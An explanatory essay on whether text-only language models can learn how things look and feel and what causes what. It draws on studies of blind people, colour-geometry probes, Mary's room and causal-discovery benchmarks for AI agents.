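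Kim and colleagues studied how far such knowledge goes and where it comes from. They asked 20 adults born blind and 20 sighted adults to sort cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or in print, into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. The table gives the average correlation between each person's piles and those of the sighted group, where 1 is perfect agreement. The last column shows how consistently sighted people described their piles, and is higher when they used few words and chose the same ones.

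| Sorting by | Sighted person with sighted group | Blind person with sighted group | Consistency of sighted descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour, which sighted people describe most consistently. They should have done best on it if they had mainly memorised descriptions such as "elephants are grey". Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers. This inference fails when related animals look different. For example, only the sighted participants put hippos, rhinos, elephants and pigs in their own pile when sorting by texture. The inference fails most for colour. Blind people's colour piles slightly matched the animals'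 evolutionary relationships (a correlation of 0.21), while sighted people's did not.

Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019), in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, suggested that visual knowledge could also come from the statistics of which words occur in similar contexts. A blind person could then learn that crows resemble ravens just from how people talk about the two. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*, denied that this works for colour. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) replied that people learn from language very differently from a system that tracks which words occur together.

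The sorting results do not settle the dispute. Sighted people can easily describe an elephant's colour but seldom do, a tendency known as reporting bias. A learner would therefore do badly on colour whether it relied on descriptions or on word statistics. Questions whose answers hardly anyone has written down are a better test.

Kim and others asked some in a 2021 experiment, which Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, describes. Blind and sighted people named a common colour for various objects, and judged how likely two examples picked at random were to be the same colour. Blind people agreed with each other less about the colours themselves, but the groups did equally well on the second question. Both thought that two stop signs were more likely to match than two cars. Even the wrong answers could be well reasoned. Some blind participants said that polar bears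 are black, to absorb heat in the cold. (Their skin is in fact black under the fur.)

Hauptman and colleagues asked blind and sighted people how many colours an object was likely to have. The 60 artefacts were in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual. In each pair, being colourful serves one object's purpose and is useless or distracting in the other. The 19 blind participants, like the sighted ones, gave more colours to the first kind. The blind participants' estimates correlated strongly (0.82) with other people's ratings of how useful colour was to each object. One of them explained that fairy-tale books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention. Reasoning from an object's purpose explains both the estimates and the reasons participants gave, though word statistics could explain some of the results, since "colourful" and "fairy tale"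 occur together in print.

GPT-4 did the same task. Its estimates correlated at about 0.5 with those of either group, somewhat below the 0.59 between blind and sighted people. On the differences within pairs, it resembled the blind participants (0.60) more than the sighted ones (0.23, too weak to rule out chance). It gave tape for scrapbooking far more colours than any group of people did. When it explained its answer about the manual, it used the phrase "most I've seen". It had seen no manuals, so the phrase presumably came from the people who wrote its training text.

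Large models are more accurate than blind people on plain colour facts. In one study, only half the blind participants called bananas yellow, while GPT-4 correctly labels aardvarks brown and axolotls pink. Smaller models sometimes label bananas green because writers mention unusual colours more often than typical ones. Blind people do not seem to make that kind of mistake. GPT-4 was trained on enough text to reproduce facts that few blind people have heard. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether it also reasons from what colours are for.

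Blind people are an imperfect comparison for a text-only model, because they have other senses. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* (2025) calls size and shape "remappable", meaning that people usually learn them by sight but can also do so by touch. Where touch is of little use, blind and sighted people still differ on fine distinctions. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) reports that both groups judge elephants to be larger than cows, but only the sighted judge bears to be larger than cows. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025), people had to convey words by silent gestures. Blind participants gestured less often than sighted ones for animals and for things that can't be handled, but just as often for things people use with their hands.

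Colour is the fairest comparison between blind people and text-only models, since no other sense detects it. But a blind person who hears about colour already knows other sensory qualities, such as warmth and pitch. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (2025) reports that blind adults' brains respond differently to "rainbow", which they cannot perceive, than to an abstract word such as "freedom", and differently again to "rain", which they can hear and feel. A text-only model cannot perceive what any of the three words refers to. The studies of blind people therefore show that a person can learn about appearance without sight, but they cannot show that a system with no senses can, so researchers have to test the models themselves.

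### How models arrange colours

Colour is convenient to test because scientists have measured how similar colours look to people. The standard colour space, CIELAB, gives each colour three coordinates, chosen so that the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues compared this space with the vectors that language models of the time gave to colour words. The two arrangements matched better than chance, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. The models had evidently learned something from text about which colours are alike.

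The match looks weak in a newer study. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, examined every layer of six models, five of them text-only. They used about 8,500 plain descriptions in ten languages, such as "dark green", and about 21,000 inventive ones in six languages, such as "garden's darkest night". At each layer, they compared the similarities among a model's vectors with the similarities among the colours people had described. Scores ran from 0 to about 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same pattern. They were highest in the early and middle layers, then fell by about 80% before the output.

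In a check with smaller samples, three of the text-only models scored highest at layer 0, before the network has combined the tokens' vectors. Much of the match therefore seems to come from what training stored with individual words. Scores also depended heavily on the words people used. Descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", peaked at 0.31 to 0.41, while others, such as "dull teal", peaked at only 0.07 to 0.10.

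A model with a low score can still contain information about colour. In the sixth layer of one model, a simple probe could tell warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy. The score compares entire vectors, which hold more than colour. The vector for a colour named "shark skin", for example, should contain something about sharks. The fall towards the output is also unsurprising, since the last layers prepare the next token, which seldom depends on a colour's exact shade. Loyola and colleagues argue further that layers with a better match do better on colour tasks. Their evidence is thin, because only 12.5% of their 120 correlations were statistically significant.

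Loyola and colleagues also found that the models' colour patterns in different languages matched each other (with scores of about 0.6 to 0.7 at layer 0) far better than they matched CIELAB. They conclude that the models learn a geometry of how people talk about colour, which different languages share, and only faintly the geometry of how colours look. If two models, or one model in two languages, arrange colours alike, they may have picked up the same habits of speech, so their agreement alone doesn't show contact with the world.

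### Taste, touch and movement

Marjieh and colleagues (2024) went beyond colour in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*. They had GPT models judge how similar pairs of stimuli were, including colours, musical tones and tastes, and compared the answers with people's. The judgments correlated in all six modalities, and the models' answers reproduced the colour wheel and the spiral in which notes an octave apart lie close together. Some of these results may come from arithmetic, since a model given the frequencies of two tones can calculate that one is double the other, which requires no knowledge of how an octave sounds.

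The largest comparison, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), covers 4,442 English words. The human ratings come from two collections, by 829 and 3,500 people. Seven of the rating scales measure qualities not tied to a particular sense, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six measure how strongly people experience what a word refers to through a given sense, and five measure how strongly they experience it by moving a given part of the body. Xu and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rate the same words. The models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked instead how strongly "human beings" experience each thing.

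Xu and colleagues then checked whether a model agreed with a person as well as one person agrees with another. They found no detectable shortfall in 16 of 28 cases on the non-sensory scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the movement scales. All the sensory and movement successes came from GPT-4. They offer two explanations for why the models did worst on movement. People may write less about what their bodies do when they use a thing, or concepts of movement may depend more on having a body. Better text could fix the first problem, but the second would be a limit on learning from text at all.

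GPT-4 and Gemini also did better than their predecessors, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, especially on scales that people associate with vision. Xu and colleagues link this to training on images, which they say the two newer models had and the older two did not. The strength of a scale's association with vision accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 26% from PaLM to Gemini. They present this as an association, and there are reasons not to infer that images caused the improvement. The newer models differed from the older ones in much besides images. GPT-4 also caught up on taste, which photographs don't record and where GPT-3.5 had been far behind. And DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4. Sources also disagree about whether GPT-4 was trained on images, since Hauptman and colleagues describe a version from June 2023 as trained exclusively on text.

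In both collections, researchers asked for a number on a named scale. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested what models produce when the prompt doesn't mention the senses. They gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind for each. A person who thinks of "art" may mention a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. They sorted the answers into sensory and motor content, feelings and internal states, social content, and purely verbal association, and measured how closely the mix for each word matched the human mix.

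No model's correlation with people was above 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Individual people would agree less, since averaging over a group removes much of the variation. In a second experiment with different words, the best model reached 0.33, compared with 0.91 for groups of people. Models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did, and their answers were closer to each other's than to people's. Larger models were no closer to people. All these words were abstract, so the results do not show how models respond to concrete words such as "lemon" or "velvet".

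The same models did much better when asked directly to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales such as colour, touch and emotion. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with about 0.89 between people, and larger models came closer to the human ratings. So the models have much of the information but seldom use it unprompted in the way people do. One possible reason is that people answer partly from memories of their own lives, which models don't have.

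In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's sensory and motor ratings, then tested it on other words. They measured how closely the similarities between words in the model's ratings matched those in people's ratings. The match rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.577 for English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but training on them also improved the model's ratings of movement. The words on which the model had done worst before training were not reliably the worst afterwards, so the gains were not uniform across words.

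A model trained on questions and answers about the senses barely improved when it was tested on ratings instead. This suggests that the successful models learned, in good part, how to give human-like ratings, though that alone would not explain why the skill carried over from Dutch to English. The training added thousands of reports from people who had smelled and touched things, which improved the models' answers about the senses but did not enable them to smell or touch.

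### Do text and pictures lead to the same place?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that as models improve, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even when they are trained on different kinds of data. If this is right, a model trained only on text and one trained only on pictures are converging on the same representation of the world.

Their measure uses pictures with captions. For each caption i, researchers find the k other captions to which the language model gives the most similar vectors, and call this set N(i). For the matching picture, they find the k pictures that the vision model treats as most similar, N′(i). The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

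$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N(i)\cap N'(i)|}{k}$$

With 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours each, chance would give a score of about 0.01. Huh and colleagues found that better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only about 0.16. That is far above chance, but most neighbours still differ between the two kinds of model.

Loyola and colleagues offer colour as a counterexample. Their models converged across languages without coming close to how colours look, so models can converge without converging on the world. Some of the likeness also has a simpler explanation. People write captions while looking at pictures, or at least knowing what they show, so similar pictures tend to get similar captions. A language model can pick up that similarity from the people who wrote the captions. This makes the result less mysterious, but the result still supports the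 claim that text carries information about what things look like.

In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) found that a prompt can make a language model's activity more similar to that of a vision model or a sound model. They gave text-only Qwen3 models a caption to continue, with an instruction to imagine seeing the scene, to imagine hearing it, or neither. They averaged each model's activity while it wrote and compared that with the activity of a vision model and a sound model. The instruction to see brought the largest model's activity closer to the vision model's and further from the sound model's, and the instruction to hear did the reverse. The effect was stronger in larger models.

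One caption named a Thai-sounding dish, nasi goreng Pattaya. Without an instruction, the model wrote about where the dish is popular, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a species of lizard in Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. When told to see the dish, the model described fried rice, omelette and sauce, and the caption's neighbours became other plates of food. The effect depended on the descriptions being right. The score fell when Wang and colleagues had the sensory words removed from what the model wrote, and adding random visual words to captions also lowered the score.

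"Perceive" is too strong a word for this. The instruction made the model's activity more like the vision model's only as it wrote out a description, not when it merely read the caption, so the prompt made it retrieve what people have written about fried rice. That is still a real ability, and it fits the finding of Chlapanis and colleagues that models have sensory information which they use mainly when asked. When a model had to answer questions about pictures from captions alone, telling it to imagine seeing them also raised its score slightly, from 64.8 to 67.1.

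Training on pictures as well as text does not always help much more. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 30 models on written questions about the senses, such as whether frying fish is louder than steaming it, or whether your elbows are higher than your hips when your hands are behind your back. Four of the models with vision had a close text-only relative, which they beat by an average of 2.3 percentage points. The best model overall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 69% right, and people got 86%. A second test measured whether a sensory word's vector was closer to its synonym's than to its opposite's. The best model on that test was BERT, an old text-only model.

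Those figures come from models that developers have long since replaced. The comparison within pairs is still informative, but it covers only one way of adding vision, which is to train a finished language model further on pictures. Many of the visual questions also required mentally rotating a shape, which is a different skill from knowing what things look like. So Yang and colleagues show that adding pictures can have little effect on what a model knows about the senses, but they don't show how much a model would gain from learning with pictures from the start.

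Pictures help with some properties more than others. Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024), in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?*, tested a model that links text with images and sounds. It matched "Joanne never took milk in her coffee" with a picture of black coffee, and an eagle "in the sky" with one whose wings were spread. It did not pick up an object's implied size or orientation, or how loud a baby would sound from down the hall. Results are better when models judge pictures directly. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, had models judge the similarity of 360 photographs of rocks. The arrangement derived from GPT-4o's judgments correlated above 0.9 with people's on lightness and shininess. Colour was again among the hardest properties to recover, even though the model could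 see the rocks. The correlation for whether a rock was reddish or greenish was 0.32, although it rose to 0.80 when the researchers allowed the arrangement two more dimensions.

### Knowing how red looks

All these comparisons measure relations, such as whether red is closer to orange than to green. Rotating all of a model's vectors together would not change the scores that Loyola and colleagues used. So even a perfect score would show only that the model had the relations right, not that it knew how red looks.

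The same limit applies to tests on people. Two people could agree on every similarity between colours even if red looked to one the way green looks to the other, another possibility that Locke raised. People normally assume that others see red as they do because their eyes and brains are similar, but nobody can make that assumption about a text-only model.

Bertrand Russell distinguished knowing truths about a thing from being acquainted with it, which means being directly aware of it, without inference. A person can know many truths about a shade of red, such as that it is darker than another, but knows the shade itself only by seeing it. Russell also held that a person can understand a statement only if every part of it is something that person is acquainted with. On this view, if a text-only model is acquainted with nothing, it cannot understand any statement.

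However, Russell's principle is hard to use against language models without also using it against people. He thought people are acquainted with the appearances of physical things and know the things themselves only by description. By this standard the lighthouse keeper is acquainted with a grey blur and a drumming sound, but knows the rain itself only by description, as the clerk does. The principle clearly separates the two only in their knowledge of how that day's rain looked and sounded. Russell also thought people can be acquainted with general qualities and relations, and it is unclear whether a model could be acquainted with a relation such as "darker than".

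In a 1982 thought experiment, Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned everything science could discover about colour and colour vision from books and a black-and-white television. Jackson argued that when she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she learns something they hadn't taught her, which is what it is like to see red. He concluded that some facts are not physical facts, but later gave up that conclusion.

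Most philosophers who reject Jackson's conclusion agree that Mary gains something. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow held that she gains abilities, such as recognising and imagining red, but no new fact. Others hold that she comes to know an old fact in a new way. Daniel Dennett is an exception. He thought that if Mary really knew everything, nothing about the tomato would surprise her, and she would notice at once if someone tried to trick her with a blue banana.

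Critics of language models can use Mary to argue that reading is not enough to know how red looks. Her story doesn't support the claim that a model knows nothing about colour, because it assumes she knows an enormous amount about colour before she sees any. Unlike a text-only model, though, Mary has seen black, white and grey, and she could recognise a tomato by its shape. Her case, like those of the blind participants, shows what someone can know without one kind of experience, but leaves open whether a system with no senses could know anything.

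In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), David Chalmers argues that a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never had any senses, is possible. Such a being could think about mathematics, for example, since the thought that seven is prime does not seem to depend on having seen or touched anything. If pure thinkers are possible, a language model's lack of senses does not by itself prove that it cannot think or understand.

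Chalmers recognises that the argument removes an objection without showing that any actual model thinks. It works best for subjects like mathematics. An opponent could accept that a pure thinker might do arithmetic but deny that it could have thoughts about rain or red. The opponent would then have to assume that nobody can think about red without having seen it, and blind people are a strong reason to reject this assumption. They ask what colour things are, answer questions about colour sensibly and correct their mistakes. A defender of the assumption would have to say either that blind people are not really thinking about colour or that their other senses make such thoughts possible.

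A text-only model that had learned how colours relate to one another might be able to use those relations to recognise colours if someone connected it to a camera. The space of colours is lopsided. For example, the brightest yellows are much lighter than the deepest blues, and people can distinguish more steps between some hues than between others. If the model had the whole arrangement right, its map of colours would therefore fit the camera's in only one way, and by finding that fit the model could in principle work out which of the camera's signals was red. It could then pick out red things, which is one of the abilities that David Lewis thought Mary gains, though it might still have no experience of red. With maps as rough as those that Loyola and colleagues found, the fit would probably be too loose to tell most shades apart.

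## Learning by watching and learning by acting

Someone who has logged barometer readings and the weather for years can forecast rain when the needle falls. But opening the case and pushing the needle down won't make it rain. The log shows what tends to accompany a low needle, but finding out what a low needle causes requires moving it. During pretraining, a language model receives an enormous record of this kind but can't intervene in anything the record describes.

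### Seeing and doing

Countries that eat more chocolate per head tend to have more Nobel laureates for their population. A 2012 paper put the correlation at 0.79, with Switzerland in the lead. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, use the case to separate seeing from doing, since wealth probably explains both figures and nobody expects chocolate to win prizes. In their simplified version, each quantity is either high or low. Half the countries are rich. A rich country has an even chance of eating a lot of chocolate and, independently, an even chance of having many laureates, while a poor country has neither. With 80 countries, the expected numbers are:

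| | Much chocolate, many laureates | Much chocolate, few laureates | Little chocolate, many laureates | Little chocolate, few laureates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 rich countries | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 poor countries | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Let X be 1 if a country eats a lot of chocolate and Y be 1 if it has many laureates. Of the 20 countries that eat a lot of chocolate, 10 have many laureates, so

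$$P(Y=1 \mid X=1) = \frac{10}{20} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Now suppose someone ships chocolate to all 80 countries until everyone eats a lot of it. Nobody becomes richer, and the same 20 countries have many laureates as before:

$$P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1)) = \frac{20}{80} = \frac{1}{4}$$

The notation do(X) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means that someone sets X from outside, regardless of what would normally have determined it.

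Without the wealth column, it is impossible to work out the right answer. The totals would be 10, 10, 10 and 50, and they would be the same if chocolate did produce laureates, in which case the shipments would raise the share to a half. Counting more countries would not help. More generally, according to a theorem that Zečević and colleagues cite, observations alone do not determine the effects of interventions unless one assumes something about the causes.

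Alaswad and colleagues apply this to language models. A model's training text gives it P(Y given X), but an agent needs P(Y given do(X)) to predict the results of its own actions. Alaswad and colleagues prefer a model that takes the action as a separate input when predicting what happens next, though they concede that such a model may also learn false causes if all its data come from watching.

### Text contains experiments

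The chocolate table lists only countries, but a corpus also contains articles about the table, and some of them explain that wealth accounts for the pattern. Zečević and colleagues call this a loophole in the theorem, because the assumptions about causes can be in the data. Their example is that temperature falls with altitude. One can learn this by fitting a causal model to measurements from many mountains, or by reading the encyclopedia article, where people who made such measurements have written down the conclusion.

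Reports of experiments are a further exception. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that the data in a scientific paper are still interventional for someone who only reads it. Raymond Davis flushed argon out of his tank and counted it, and the published figures are the results of that action no matter who reads them. So a passive learner, which does nothing itself, can still get data from other people's interventions.

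Ordinary prose is also full of actions and their consequences. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) says that the same training objective implicitly teaches several kinds of prediction, depending on what comes before the missing word. To continue "she poured water on the fire and", a model has to predict the result of an action. To continue "the fire went out because she had", it has to infer the action from its result.

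Text is still an unreliable record of causes. An encyclopedia may be right about altitude, but old medical books state just as firmly that bleeding cures fever. Many sentences also leave out whether anyone intervened. "The needle was low and it rained" could have been written by a keeper who only watched the needle or by one who pushed it down.

### Repeating causes and learning to look for them

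Zečević and colleagues conjecture that models answer causal questions correctly only because their training text contained the answers and repeating them reduced the training loss. They call such models "causal parrots". GPT-3 got 45% right on a set of 20 questions such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. It got all of them right when given a few worked examples, and GPT-4 did so without examples.

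They say that two of the three things they would have to show to prove the conjecture are practically impossible to check. They suspect that GPT-4 was trained on their questions, since an earlier version of the paper was already public. But GPT-4 also correctly answered all six questions about made-up things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, whose effects no encyclopedia describes. Even if the model was repeating a familiar pattern of words, a pattern that gives the right answer whatever words fill it is hard to tell apart from a rule of inference.

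Everyday questions are a poor test of the conjecture because, as *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) argues, they mix causal knowledge with causal reasoning. A model that has read that smoking causes cancer does not need to infer it. Problems with abstract variables avoid this, and some models do seem to repeat learned patterns on them instead of reasoning. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) describes models that learned, through extra training, to infer causes from lists of correlations, but failed when someone relabelled the variables. It also found that newer models, which write out their reasoning first, did better than conventional ones.

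Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a passive learner could pick up a strategy for finding causes without being told the strategy. They built small systems of five variables, A to E, and changed the causal links between them from one episode to the next. An expert program first set each variable in turn and noted what else changed. It then used the results to push one chosen variable as high as possible. They trained a network only to imitate recordings of the expert.

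In the recordings, D never affected E, even indirectly, but in the test D was on the strongest route to E. The network ran its own experiments, found the link, and earned nearly the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than those of simpler rules, such as following the correlations or repeating whichever action had changed the target most. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the network learned to experiment on just those five, including in combinations it had never seen.

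Chinchilla, a language model that had only been pretrained, was also tested on a word game that required experiments to determine whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. The prompt contained four example games covering two of these properties. Chinchilla could apply the same experimental strategy to the third property, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. The network in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment learned how to experiment from recordings, then found the link between D and E by acting, not from its training data. This counts against the view that a passive learner can only repeat the causes it has been told about, but it supports the view that discovering a new cause requires someone to intervene. The evidence is also limited to small systems with no feedback loops and few possible experiments.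 The network had a perfect expert to copy, whereas most text gives only a partial account of what an experimenter did.

### What agents do when they can experiment

Several benchmarks from 2026 gave language models unfamiliar systems to experiment on. In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model receives measurements of some crystals and then predicts the resonance frequency of another. Hidden equations connect the crystals' properties. With six variables and measurements only, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time, but scored only 0.47 out of 1 for identifying which properties affect which. When it could also change one crystal's properties and see the result, its prediction accuracy fell to 80%, while its score for identifying the causes rose to 0.80. As with the networks trained on planetary orbits, good prediction did not require good knowledge of the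 mechanism.

Yang and colleagues gave a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, a ready-made series of interventions on four variables instead of letting it choose its own. Its predictions improved to 90%, but its account of the causes got worse. When models chose their own experiments, they tended to stop with about half of them unused, and some of their final hypotheses contradicted the data they had collected.

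In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026), a standard algorithm recovered causal links better than the language models did. It scored 42.7%, compared with 31.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22.9% for GPT-5.4. However, graphs drawn at random scored 23.6%, and Deb and colleagues present the results as a check on the benchmark itself.

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Bench*, studied where the mistakes come from. A model could request a limited amount of data from observations and experiments, and had to find which variables affect an outcome directly. Suppose fertiliser makes a plant grow more leaves, and leaves raise the yield. To find out whether fertiliser also affects the yield directly, an experimenter has to change the amount of fertiliser while keeping the leaves the same. When Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the results of controlled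 experiments like this, it found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 cases. When they gave it results from experiments that let the other variables change, it did so in 9. Across all 13 models, they attributed 94.5% of the errors to the choice of experiments rather than the final inference.

With 125 times the budget, Sonnet 4.6 got 78% of cases right instead of 17%, but it still rarely ran controlled experiments. It ran one in 15% of cases at the largest budget and none at any smaller budget. Three other models ran controlled experiments when given written instructions, with final scores of 87%, 73% and 40%. GPT-6 Astra ran them unprompted and got every case right. A conventional statistical procedure with the same default budget got 299 of 300 trials right on problems of this kind, so the task is not hard for someone who knows the method.

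Agents did worse when they had to decide for themselves what to investigate. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on failing production systems, such as a greenhouse, each with about 25 controls. The agent had 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a fix. The designers assigned the controls' effects at random, so knowing about greenhouses didn't help. GPT-6 Astra gave a working fix and a largely correct explanation in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never did, although it scored 96% on a separate test that asked specific causal questions, on which GPT-6 Astra scored only 62%. Agents that tried a working fix nearly always recommended it, so the difficulty was thinking of the right thing to try.

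This pattern may be partly due to what people publish. Papers describe the experiments researchers ran and what they concluded, but seldom the experiments they considered and dropped. A model trained on papers therefore gets far more practice at interpreting results than at choosing what to do next. None of the benchmarks tested this explanation.

### Mistaking one's own output for evidence

An agent that reads back the text it produces can make an error that an observer cannot. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the error with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings of the expert but never receives the prize's location.

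As a predictor, the model does well. It gives each box a probability of one half, and once the expert opens a box, it correctly predicts a prize. Now the model has to choose. It picks box 1 at random and treats its own choice as it treated the expert's. In the recordings, whoever opened box 1 found the prize there, so the model becomes certain of a prize:

$$P(\text{prize} \mid \text{box 1}) = 1 \qquad\text{but}\qquad P(\text{prize} \mid do(\text{box 1})) = \frac{1}{2}$$

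The expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was because the prize's location determined that choice. The model's choice didn't depend on the prize at all, so it isn't evidence of the location. The hidden location has the same role here as wealth in the chocolate example.

When a keeper writes "rain" in a weather log, the entry is evidence of rain because the keeper looked. If a model fills a gap in the log with "rain" because that is the most common entry, it may go on to describe wet rocks and a full gauge as though someone had looked. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that guesses that a paper's author is called Maxwell, reads its own guess, and then writes as if the name were established.

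To avoid the error, a system has to update its beliefs about hidden facts from what it observes but not from its own choice of action, even though the same choice by an expert would be evidence. It can still learn from the effects of its actions. A model that opens box 1 and finds a frog has learned where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues compare this with the brain, which is thought to send a copy of each muscle command to the senses. This may be why people can't tickle themselves. In their simulation with five slot machines, an imitator that treated its own choices as evidence kept mostly to a poor machine in two of three runs, while one that treated them as interventions found the best machine each time.

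How often this affects current language models is uncertain. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the observations reveal a great deal about the hidden facts, as when the user has pasted in the whole log. Chat systems also mark which words came from the user and which from the model, so the model has the information it needs to tell them apart. Training on the model's own output should help too. Douglas and colleagues trained a small network on a padlock game in which experts knew a code that the network could only partly learn. The network was far too confident that its own attempts had opened the lock. After further training on its own games, its overconfidence fell from 1.39 to 0.18, on a measure where 0 is a correct prediction. Douglas and colleagues left tests on full-scale language models to later work.

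*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers interrupted a model's reasoning about a move on a grid. They inserted the claim that a second look at the grid had shown a different move to be correct, though no second look had taken place. The model always switched to the new move if it had given its preferred move a probability below 0.7, and it switched in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was 0.95 or more. It gave a lot of weight to a report of an observation simply because the report appeared in its own reasoning. This is not exactly the error in the box example, since it can be sensible to change one's mind after being told that a check found a mistake.

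### Cameras, search results, tests and instruments

Most current systems have more to go on than their training text and the user's words. The table compares four common inputs.

| Input | What the model could be observing | Does someone describe it first? | Can the model change it and look again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image | The scene | No | Only if it controls something in view, or the camera |
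| Search result | The web page | Usually | No |
| Output of a program the model runs | What the program does | No | Yes |
| Laboratory instrument | The sample or process | No | Yes, if it also controls the apparatus |

An image of the rain reaches the model without a keeper who decides that it counts as rain. It may also include details the keeper would have left out, such as the size of the drops. It comes much closer than the log to Shapere's requirement that information arrive from the thing without interference. But a photograph of wet rocks does not show whether rain or a wave wetted them, and a million photographs might leave the question open. A camera adds observation in the ordinary sense and, unless the model can act, only the first of Pearl's two probabilities. (Training on pictures is another matter, and the studies of colour and touch found that it sometimes changed little.)

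A search result usually gives the model more testimony. It solves the problem of the knowledge cutoff, because the page may be from this morning, but the model still learns about rain, for example, only from what the page's author reports. The exception is a page generated by an instrument, such as a live feed from an automatic rain gauge.

A model whose only input is text can still observe something other than text, and intervene on it, by running programs. Suppose the model writes a program, runs it and gets an error message. The message is text, but what the program did determined it, much as the petrol in a tank determines the position of the needle on a fuel gauge. Nobody had to judge that the program had failed and decide to say so. The model can then run a controlled experiment by changing one line, keeping everything else the same and running the program again. However, it observes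 only a computer, and a passed test shows only that the program did what whoever wrote the test expected.

An instrument extends this to physical things. A model that sets a heater and then reads a thermometer can learn what heating does to a sample, even one nobody has written about. Liu and colleagues note that language-model agents already plan and carry out scientific experiments. If the model can also check the thermometer in melting ice, it can test its source, which it can't do when the source is a keeper who died a century ago.

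Under Sellars's standard, an observer needs a good connection and must also know how reliable its reports are. Sonnet 4.6's correct answers fell from 14 to 9 when the experiments lacked controls, which suggests that it was not good at judging what its data could support. In Pessoa's view, none of the four inputs would make an unconscious model an observer.

What a model can observe also depends on what its developers have connected it to. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model trained to predict what an environment would return to an agent. In its search setting, the model writes results that a search engine might have shown and avoids giving away the answer. An agent can practise in this simulation, but it observes no web pages there, however realistic the text looks. Even if a real search returned the same words as the simulation, only the agent that used the real search would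 have learned anything about the web.

### Reading a result and learning from it

A thermometer reading in the prompt, like a pasted log, is lost when the conversation ends unless someone saves it or trains the model on it. The main way to train a model on such results is reinforcement learning, which makes the attempts that a program scores as successful more likely. This changes what the model tends to do but doesn't store the individual results. The change depends on how programs actually behaved, not on what anyone wrote about them. A single pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, so this kind of learning needs a great many attempts, and it covers only what developers have found a way to score.

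A card game in Douglas and colleagues' paper shows why training a model on its own actions can matter even when it has a perfect record of other people's actions. A player chooses a heart or a diamond three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. Those who start with a heart win half their games, while those who start with a diamond win only a quarter, because they usually choose a heart later. Two thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart, and a model that imitates winners will do so two thirds of the time. If it started with a diamond instead, it would go on to choose two more diamonds and be certain to win.

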